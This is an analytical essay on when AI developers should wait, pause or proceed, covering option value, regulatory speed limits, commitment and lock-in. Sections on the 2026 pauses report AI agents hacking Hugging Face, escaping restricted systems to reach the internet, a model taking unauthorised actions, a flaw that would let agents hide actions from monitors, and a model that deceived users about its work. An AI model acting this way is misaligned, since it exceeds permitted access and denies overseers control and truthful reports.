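Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. For an all-or-nothing commitment, the prospect of learning more always counts against committing. Epstein found the same in one case with intermediate choices, where a planner decides how much of a district's farmland to pave for highways and can never restore it. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it paves now. But in a model of household saving and another of a firm, the prospect of learning more could shift the initial choice in either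 direction.

Under Epstein's condition, whether better information should make a decision-maker hold back more depends on how the value of holding back a little more varies with their later beliefs. Better information spreads those beliefs out, so the decision-maker more often ends up nearly certain one way or the other. If the value curves upwards as beliefs change (is convex), this spread raises its average, and the decision-maker should hold back more. If it curves downwards, they should hold back less. For example, leaving an extra hectare of farmland unpaved is worth nothing if the planner would pave it later anyway, but worth something if farmland turns out to be scarce. As the planner becomes more confident that farmland will be scarce, this value stays at zero and then rises, so it curves upwards.

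Saving works differently. Suppose someone has 120 units of money and wants to spend the same amount this year and next. They can put their savings in a bank deposit, which keeps its value, or in either of two funds, one of which will double in value while the other becomes worthless. If they will never know which fund is which, and refuse to gamble, the sensible plan is to spend 60 now and deposit 60. If they will find out in time to choose the right fund, they can spend 80 now and invest 40, which will grow to 80. The prospect of learning therefore increases this year's spending, which is irreversible, by a third.

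A later abstract, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, reports that learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. It also finds that this effect does not hold when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between years, as this saver is.

Similarly, an AI developer that has promised to keep its total risk for the year under a limit may expect much better safety tests by the summer. It could reasonably use more of the limit in the spring, since each later release would need less of it. That reasoning is only as good as the forecast about the tests.

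### When only use can teach

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, development produces the information. Oil companies off the California coast, for example, drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. If developing is the only way to learn, the case for some development becomes stronger.

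How much development is worth doing for the sake of learning depends on how soon further development stops yielding new information. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, so the smallest possible amount is enough. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning which depends on development was fairly rare in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is usually about what people would lose. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest.

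AI involves both kinds of learning, because tests before release show how a model behaves but not how people will come to rely on it. If the uncertainty in the release example is about that reliance, the developer learns nothing by waiting, so r is zero and the developer should release now.

The developer may do better, though, by first running a trial as a limited service that it can end. The trial might cost 3 units and have a 90 per cent chance of revealing which case holds. It would then be worth −3 + 10 + 0.9 × 18 = 23.2, more than releasing now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies adopting AI, finding that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds the pilot's cost.

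A trial before an irreversible decision has to test the risks of that decision. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which people who use it through the developer's servers cannot do. Even a long trial of the hosted service without incidents would therefore provide little evidence about the main danger of publishing the weights.

### What delay destroys

So far, we have assumed that waiting loses the developer 10 units and changes nothing else. But delay can also do permanent damage. If a rival takes the market first, the good case might be worth only g units instead of 40. Waiting is then worth 0.7g, which exceeds 20 only if g is above about 28.6. Even with perfect tests, the decision would reverse again if delay permanently destroyed a little over 28 per cent of the benefit.

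A developer's loss from waiting differs from society's, though developers have an obvious reason to present the two as the same. A developer that falls behind loses customers, but its rival gains much of what it loses. Society loses if the rival is less careful, or if people go without something useful in the meantime.

The most serious permanent harm from delay is death. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his writing on the dangers of AI, compares building such AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

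His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If the technology added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

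The 97 per cent figure also comes from an unusual comparison, between launching at once and never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In a rough version of the calculation, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent, and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Each year 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live.

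| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Share of people still alive | Chance of being alive and surviving the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 97.5% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 95.1% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 88.1% | 82.3% |

A three-year delay is best, though two or four years would be nearly as good. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is also usually a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He finds that an early launch is better both when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and when it is very slow, because waiting gains too little. An exception is when the initial risk is extreme and hardly falls at all, in which case it is best never to launch.

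Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

Bostrom also models safety tests. The decision-maker starts with no idea which of seven levels, from 1 to 99 per cent, the risk is at. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures, which is impossible if the date is fixed in advance. His argument is therefore compatible with quasi-option value. He disagrees with advocates of a very long pause partly about how long useful information and safety improvements will keep arriving.

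### Whose lives count

The largest assumption in these models is that only people alive now matter. Bostrom states this openly, and in comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that it is the correct stance or the one he endorses overall. In 2003, he showed that if future generations also count, very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

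The example in the table shows how much this changes. If future generations vastly outnumber the living, deaths during the wait hardly affect the total, and the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. With that chance set at 0.1 per cent a year for illustration, and the facts about AI unchanged, the best delay rises from three years to about 17, provided that safety research keeps up its pace.

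Other medical advances would change the answer even for existing people. Bostrom suggests, for example, that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without such AI, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see the launch.

Bostrom summarises two papers by the economist Charles Jones on economic growth and risk. In the first, from 2016, Jones argued that richer societies gain less from extra consumption but still value extra years of life highly, so it can be best for them to restrain growth or direct research towards safety. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he studied how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

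Suppose people would accept a 4 per cent risk of extinction to double their income, and running the AI long enough to do so carries a 3 per cent risk. They should run it. A second doubling would carry the same risk again. If it is worth half as much to them as the first, they would accept only a 2 per cent risk for it, so they should stop. If it is worth as much as the first, they should carry on. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces death rates, presumably because lives are then at stake whether or not they run it.

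Bostrom also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2020 that the world may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it raises the short-term danger. On this view, a slow path keeps options open but also leaves people exposed to existing dangers for longer.

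A pause may also be hard to reverse. Bostrom lists many ways one could go wrong. It might come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress jumped dangerously when it ended. Or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. The release example assumes that the developer can still release next year. If there were more than a two-in-seven chance that it would never be able to release, releasing now would be better than waiting, even with perfect tests.

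Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. He favours a short pause after the capability exists, and some of them would count against that too. Still, anyone who defends a delay as the reversible choice has to show that people could end it.

### What economists assume about learning

Economists who study AI regulation disagree more about where information comes from than about irreversibility. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) sorts earlier models by what they assume about this.

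In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's dangers by waiting. Everyone receives the same information, and it arrives regardless of what firms and regulators do, as in Arrow and Fisher's independent learning. This is the most favourable setting for restraint, because holding back gives up some benefits but no knowledge.

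Joshua Gans (2025) and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) assume learning by doing. In Gans's model, people learn about a technology's harms only by adopting it, so a regulator that banned an AI product until its risks were clear would wait forever. Gans also allows a regulator to make firms pay for harm after it happens, so the rules need not anticipate every danger. This helps less with harms too large for any firm to pay for.

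Neither assumption fully describes AI, and the choice between them can determine whether a model favors waiting or use. Both groups also leave out a problem for regulators, which is that a developer often learns things about its own AI model that they don't.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that develops a technology step by step and learns privately about its harms only by developing it. The firm has a stronger interest in continuing than society does, perhaps because it bears only part of the damage. Suppose a further step brings 10 units of benefit if the technology is safe and does 60 units of harm if it is dangerous, of which the firm bears 20. Ignoring what the step would teach, the firm wants to continue until the chance of danger reaches one in three, while society would want to stop at one in seven.

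Between those two figures the firm shows what the paper calls weak optimism: it believes continuing is worthwhile for itself, but society, with the same belief about the danger, would want it to stop. A run of steps without a disaster can produce weak optimism. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a visible disaster at one step in five. Two steps without a disaster reduce the chance of danger to about 22 per cent. The firm is now more confident, but society should still want it to stop. A tax on each step may not prevent this, and in the worst case the loss to society has no upper limit. The paper recommends a hard quota on development, with no extra tax on each step below it.

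### A speed limit on scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* combines the two kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses the level of a technology, such as how capable an AI is or how widely people use it. The level can never fall. The technology is either beneficial, in which case more of it is better, or harmful, in which case more of it is worse. The firm learns about which it is from both higher levels and the passage of time. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so a small, long trial and a large, quick launch may both miss them.

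The regulator sees some of this information, and the firm sees at least as much. If society's benefit is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is a rising, convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity means that, compared with society, the firm gives more weight to large gains or less weight to large losses. The regulator doesn't know g or what else the firm might learn. It can impose taxes that depend on the whole path of development so far, including an infinite tax, which amounts to a ban.

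Koh and Sanguanmoo first ask what the regulator would do if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. The solution gives a maximum level for each period, which depends on the evidence so far. They then use these levels as caps. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, but it may not exceed it. Good evidence raises the next cap and bad evidence leaves it unchanged, so they call the policy an adaptive speed limit.

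The release example is a small case of this. A regulator that expected public test results within a year would set the cap at zero for the first year, because waiting is worth 28 and releasing now is worth 20. In the second year it would allow the release if the results were good.

The policy is optimal in the sense that it guarantees society the highest possible worst-case payoff across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. The proof has two halves, and the first sets an upper limit on this guarantee. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no system of taxes can do better than the regulator would by steering the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that.

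The other half shows that the cap guarantees at least as much. A firm that reaches the cap does what the regulator would have done. A firm that stops short of it must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger or a wish to stay small in case bad news arrives later. Since the firm gives less weight to harm than society does, any reason strong enough to hold the firm back is also strong enough for society to want it to hold back. In the step-by-step example, a firm that stops voluntarily must think the chance of danger is above one in three, and society would have wanted it to stop long before.

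The release example also shows the drawback of this kind of guarantee. Assume again that the firm bears only 20 of the 60 units of harm. Without a cap, a firm with no extra information expects 10 + 28 − 6 = 32 from releasing now and 28 from waiting, so it releases and society gets 20. A firm that already knows which case holds releases now only in the good case, and society gets 0.7 × 50 = 35. With the cap, society gets 28 with either firm. The cap therefore raises the worst-case result from 20 to 28, but lowers the result from 35 to 28 if the firm is well informed. A regulator with strong evidence that a developer understands its own model might reasonably prefer a different rule.

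### Why the regulator would keep to it

A good policy is of limited use if the regulator will want to abandon it halfway. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well in every case the regulator considers possible and better in some. They describe several ways a policy can fail this test. The firm might change its behaviour now to influence later rules. The regulator might rule out the cases that justified a strict policy, and then see no reason to keep it. Or the technology might advance so far that enforcing the original plan no longer benefits the regulator.

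They prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and optimal in the worst case. Every policy that is optimal in the worst case has to set the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. Such policies can differ only in the payments they attach to levels below the cap. Some of them make stopping early more expensive for the firm than carrying on to the cap. A regulator partway through such a scheme would want to flatten the payments so that a firm that has seen signs of danger would be freer to stop, which means the scheme isn't time-consistent. The speed limit has no payments below the cap, so the regulator would have nothing to flatten.

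The same reasoning can apply to work that makes the technology safer, as well as to work that reveals how safe it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo suppose that a harmful technology becomes beneficial at some rate as researchers or lawmakers find remedies, and that remedies are no easier to find once the technology is large. A speed limit calculated for this case has the same two properties.

The model has one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out the usual objections to slowing AI down, which are that a rival may overtake a developer held at the cap and that a foreign government may set no cap. It also treats the technology as either good or bad, although the same AI system could help both biologists and criminals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. These are large gaps, because a regulator can't use the theorem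 without a measure of "level" that a developer can't easily evade.

They also suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, when they wrote, and scaling had taught people a great deal. The lessons from scaling are a fair example of learning by doing. The absence of significant harm is a weaker reason because, as their own earlier paper explains, if a technology's potential harms are rare and extreme, a regulator would probably see several years without a disaster whether or not the technology was dangerous.

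Finally, time-consistency means only that a regulator whose aims stay the same would have no reason of its own to abandon the cap. A new government that cared less about the harm, or more about the developer's profits, could calculate a different cap and consider it just as optimal.

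## What if later decision-makers do not do what the plan assumes?

Companies, like governments, can abandon plans. Many plans for AI are to proceed now and stop later if it looks dangerous, which works only if the people in charge later do stop. By then the company may have new managers, impatient investors or a rival close behind. Follow-through is the probability that later decision-makers do what the plan relies on, and anyone deciding whether to proceed has to estimate it.

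### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

People often break plans even when nothing unexpected has happened. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, imagines offering someone $100 next week or $110 in two weeks. She values money 5 per cent less for each week of delay, and takes off a further 5 per cent if she can't have it immediately. Today the $100 is worth 100 × 0.95², or $90.25, to her and the $110 is worth 110 × 0.95³, or about $94.31, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. A week later she can have the $100 at once, so she values it in full, while the $110 is worth only about $99.28 to her. She takes the $100, although the offer is the same and she has learned nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, where a series of choices doesn't suit a person's concerns even though each choice seems to.

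The economist Robert Strotz drew attention to such reversals in the 1950s. Another economist, Peter Hammond, later used an example with the same structure as many AI plans, in which someone is curious about an addictive drug. He would most like to try it and then stop, and he would rather never try it than become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will want to keep taking it.

A naive chooser assumes he will keep to his plan, so he tries the drug and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from the last decision, as in Bellman's method. But for each later stage he uses the choice he expects to make then, even if he would now want a different one. He concludes that trying the drug would lead to addiction, so he doesn't try it.

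A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops, because that was the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Judged by what they wanted at the start, resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones, who have to settle for second best. But someone who now wants to continue seems to have no reason to follow a plan he no longer likes. McClennen replies, roughly, that people who can keep to their plans do better overall, and can still see this when the time comes to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives them a reason to stop or only describes a useful habit.

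In practice, a developer may resolve to stop and still not be resolute. If it wrongly believes it will keep to its plan, it makes the same first decision as a naive developer.

Some evidence suggests that people rarely predict their own lapses. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* describes an experiment that recorded both what subjects chose and how they valued the situations they faced, in order to tell the three types apart. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. A company might do better than individuals in a laboratory, since its board and lawyers can ask awkward questions.

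Naivety also comes in degrees. Le Yaouanq defines naive decision-makers as people who systematically underestimate how often they will deviate from their plans. By that definition, a developer that expects to stop in nine cases out of ten, but would stop in only six, is naive even though it admits that it might not stop.

### Could stop or would stop

Should a developer take the first step if it could stop later but wouldn't? Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of question since the 1970s, mostly through the case of Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits Holly Smith with the original 1978 version. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a variation in 1986.

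A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job interview. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and never reviews it, the student will get no job. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would not do it.

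According to possibilism, she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she can perform over her life. According to actualism, she should decline, because things would go better if she declined than if she agreed.

A developer considering a more capable model may face the same three outcomes. The best would be to train the model and stop if the tests go badly, the second best would be not to train it, and the worst would be to train it and carry on whatever the tests show. A possibilist would approve the training if the developer is able to stop, while an actualist would also want to know whether it would stop.

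Both answers have drawbacks. Possibilism recommends a first step that leads to the worst result. Actualism seems to let people escape duties by being unreliable. For example, a company could argue that it has no duty to promise a pause because it would break the promise. Timmerman describes a hybrid view with two senses of "ought". The practical sense allows for the agent's shortcomings and may recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. On this view, a developer that can't trust itself should not train the model, but it is still to blame for being unable to take the better course. That seems the most useful answer for an approval committee, which can act on the practical advice without excusing anyone.

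Timmerman also mentions securitism. Securitists ask, roughly, what the agent could ensure through her present intentions, so they would ask whether the board can do anything today that settles whether the company will stop. *Probabilism* proposes another solution for people who think the future is open, meaning that there may be no fact yet about what the professor would freely do. A developer that accepts this view of the future can still ask how likely it is to stop.

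The dispute matters much less when somebody else makes the later decision. Possibilists say the professor should assume she will act as well as she can, because her future actions are up to her. A regulator that approves a training run does not control whether the developer will stop, and neither does a director who will have left by then. Both have to predict what the developer will do, as they would any other circumstance, and a possibilist can agree.

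### Follow-through in the release example

In the release example, publishing now was worth 20 units and waiting a year for test results was worth 10 + 18r, where r was the chance that the tests would give an answer. This assumed that the developer would withhold the weights after a bad result. Suppose it does so only with probability f, its follow-through, and otherwise publishes anyway. The developer avoids the expected loss of 18 units only if the tests reveal the danger and it acts on them:

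```
value of waiting = 10 + 18 × r × f
```

Waiting is better than publishing now only if r × f is above 5/9, or about 0.56. With fairly good tests (r = 0.8) and weak follow-through (f = 0.6), the product is 0.48 and waiting is worth 18.64 units. A naive developer would assume that f is 1, value waiting at 24.4 units and wait. A sophisticated developer, who accounts for the weak follow-through, would publish now. Perfect tests would raise the value of waiting only to 20.8 units, just enough to justify it. If the tests stayed the same, f would have to be above about 0.69 for waiting to be better.

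In this example, a developer that doubts it would heed a warning has more reason to publish sooner. Publishing is worth 20 units even without tests, so waiting for a warning that the developer will probably ignore mostly wastes a year. But when the first step is worth taking only if the developer is likely to stop later, weak follow-through is a reason not to take that step.

For instance, suppose a new model has a 0.7 chance of bringing 40 units of benefit and a 0.3 chance of doing 200 units of harm once it is in use. Tests after training would detect the danger 80 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, and the developer plans to shelve the model if the tests detect danger. If the developer always keeps to this plan, the expected value of training is 28 − 60 × 0.2 = 16 units. Now suppose that f, the chance that the developer keeps to the plan after the tests detect danger, is 0.6. The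 developer then shelves a dangerous model only 48 per cent of the time, and the expected value of training falls to 28 − 60 × 0.52 = −3.2 units, so the developer should not start. The expected value is zero when f is two-thirds.

The values of r and f are probably related, although the formula treats them as separate. A developer that would lose a lot by stopping has a motive to read an ambiguous result as a pass, or to leave out the test it is most likely to fail. Anyone who estimates r from the quality of the available tests and f from the developer's promises is therefore likely to overestimate their product.

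### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a plan of this kind. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and instead promised safeguards, risk reports and published evaluations.

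Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz began his article on broken plans with the same story.

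Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument is that the plan was wrong, which is different from admitting a lack of will to follow it. The difference matters little to anyone who relied on the plan, because f measures how often the stop happens, regardless of why it sometimes doesn't. Anthropic could also have foreseen, when it made the pledge, that competition would be a reason not to stop.

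In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he thinks people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made later cooperation between companies and governments harder. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake.

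Anthropic announced the change, as a sophisticated chooser would. But a sophisticated chooser who expects not to stop would also reconsider whether to start, and Anthropic kept developing more capable models. Its implicit justification is that rivals would take the same steps anyway.

In this episode, Anthropic changed the plan rather than ignoring a warning. A company can remove a plan to stop before anyone has to carry it out, so an estimate of f has to include the chance of this.

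### The pauses of 2026

Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training anyway. The table lists the main cases from the second half of 2026.

| When | Developer | Reason | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model might be dangerous at hacking | One stage of training for models meant for release | Two weeks |
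| Summer | Anthropic | Two incidents with models under test | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | Deception and overstepping in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, though OpenAI kept the base model |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

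In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well, on models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published.

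In a later post, OpenAI restated its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough, and wrote that it had acted on this commitment with the summer pause. The same post makes clear that the pause did not halt all research.

One of OpenAI's new monitoring rules may be better evidence about follow-through than the pause itself. If staff receive a highest-priority alert about a model and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity, and nobody has to weigh the competition first. Staff are probably more likely to follow a rule like this than directors are to follow a plan to halt a whole research programme.

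Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. The end of the disruption therefore depended on meeting those criteria, which Anthropic set, as well as on a date.

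OpenAI's September pause was shorter but covered more. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the event that triggered it to 20 September. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, after making repairs. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

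Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had also found weaknesses in a separate review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

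The shelved release was a separate decision about a different model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before pressing on with tasks. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

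This is the clearest case in the table of a developer testing a model, finding a problem and acting before release. It was also a fairly easy case, because a model that deceives its customers is a poor product, so safety and profit favored the same decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. A plan to stop is hardest to follow when a model is dangerous to other people but very useful to paying customers.

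### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November looks more like what a cautious plan requires, because it came before any accident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes him as saying that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

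Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and their price rose after it announced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were up about 7 per cent when trading opened, and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they closed 15.9 per cent higher. The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Either way, the episode does not show what Anthropic would do if investors objected.

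*Same Song, New Ticker* also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It adds that the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that two new models came out ten days before the listing. These points make it hard to use the delay to measure follow-through, because an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic's actions differed from what it would have done anyway. They don't show that the delay was fake, and the post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

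### From short pauses to long ones

The cases in the table show that developers under competition sometimes stop for safety, but they aren't enough to calculate f. An outsider would also need to know how many warnings should have led to a stop, including those that a company dismissed privately. Dismissed warnings are less likely to become public than pauses are.

Several of the pauses also came after the harm. OpenAI paused after its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so the accident itself was the signal to pause. Waiting for an accident can work when the damage is limited and the company can repair its systems, but it would not work for a published set of weights or for a first accident too large to recover from.

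Longer pauses are also less likely to be completed, because a decision to stop can be reversed at any later meeting, whereas a decision to publish weights takes effect once. Suppose a developer reconsiders its pause every month and has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each time. Its chance of completing a year-long pause is only 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. In practice, the chance might fall faster as memories of the incident fade and rivals catch up.

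Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer leads its nearest rival by three months, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the lead and a six-week delay nearly half of it. A year's pause would be four times as long as the lead. Evidence that a company will accept an 11-day pause is therefore only weak evidence that it would accept a year-long one.

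Neither company claims to be ready for a long stop. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman wrote in September that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

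That last promise depends on r as much as on f. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe AI is possible nor how he would discover that he was wrong. A developer could sincerely intend to stop if it discovered such a mistake, but never discover it. Outside evaluators could help, and Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz thinks developers have not kept their promise to give evaluators full employee-like access.

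A developer's follow-through also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Suppose a developer would act on a warning with probability 0.8 if it knew its main rival would stop too, and 0.3 if it knew the rival would carry on. If it assumes even odds, f is 0.55. For f to reach the 0.69 that made waiting worthwhile in the release example, the developer would have to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival would stop.

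Anthropic's own policy gives some idea of how large this effect might be. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait on its own, about a fifth as long. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

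## How does an early choice become locked in?

An early choice can become permanent without anyone intending it, when each person who goes along with it gives the next person more reason to do the same. This can happen even if everyone keeps their promises, sticks to their plans, and chooses sensibly among the options they have.

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process. He set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and later published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

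### Two technologies and a line of buyers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys and keeps whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) naturally prefer B.

A technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. This may happen because engineers improve the design by watching people use it, or because users benefit from being compatible with one another. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

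Suppose that each earlier adoption adds 0.5 units to a technology's value:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first everyone buys their favourite. If A gets ahead by four adoptions, its lead is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, which exactly cancels a type S buyer's preference for B. Once the lead exceeds four, type S buyers choose A as well, so every purchase widens the lead and nobody buys B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than four ahead. The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this threshold as a point of no return.

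The order in which buyers arrive decides which technology wins. Until one technology crosses the threshold, the lead rises and falls like winnings in a coin-tossing game. If indifferent buyers choose at random, the market locks in after about 20 purchases on average. Each technology starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning, but if the first two buyers are both type R, A's chance rises to about 73 per cent.

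Arthur calls such influences "historical small events". He means anything an observer wouldn't know even after learning everyone's costs and preferences, such as whose old machine wears out first. These events don't affect the final market split between two technologies if each becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good sites for dams. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, and each ends up with about half the market, whatever order the buyers arrive in.

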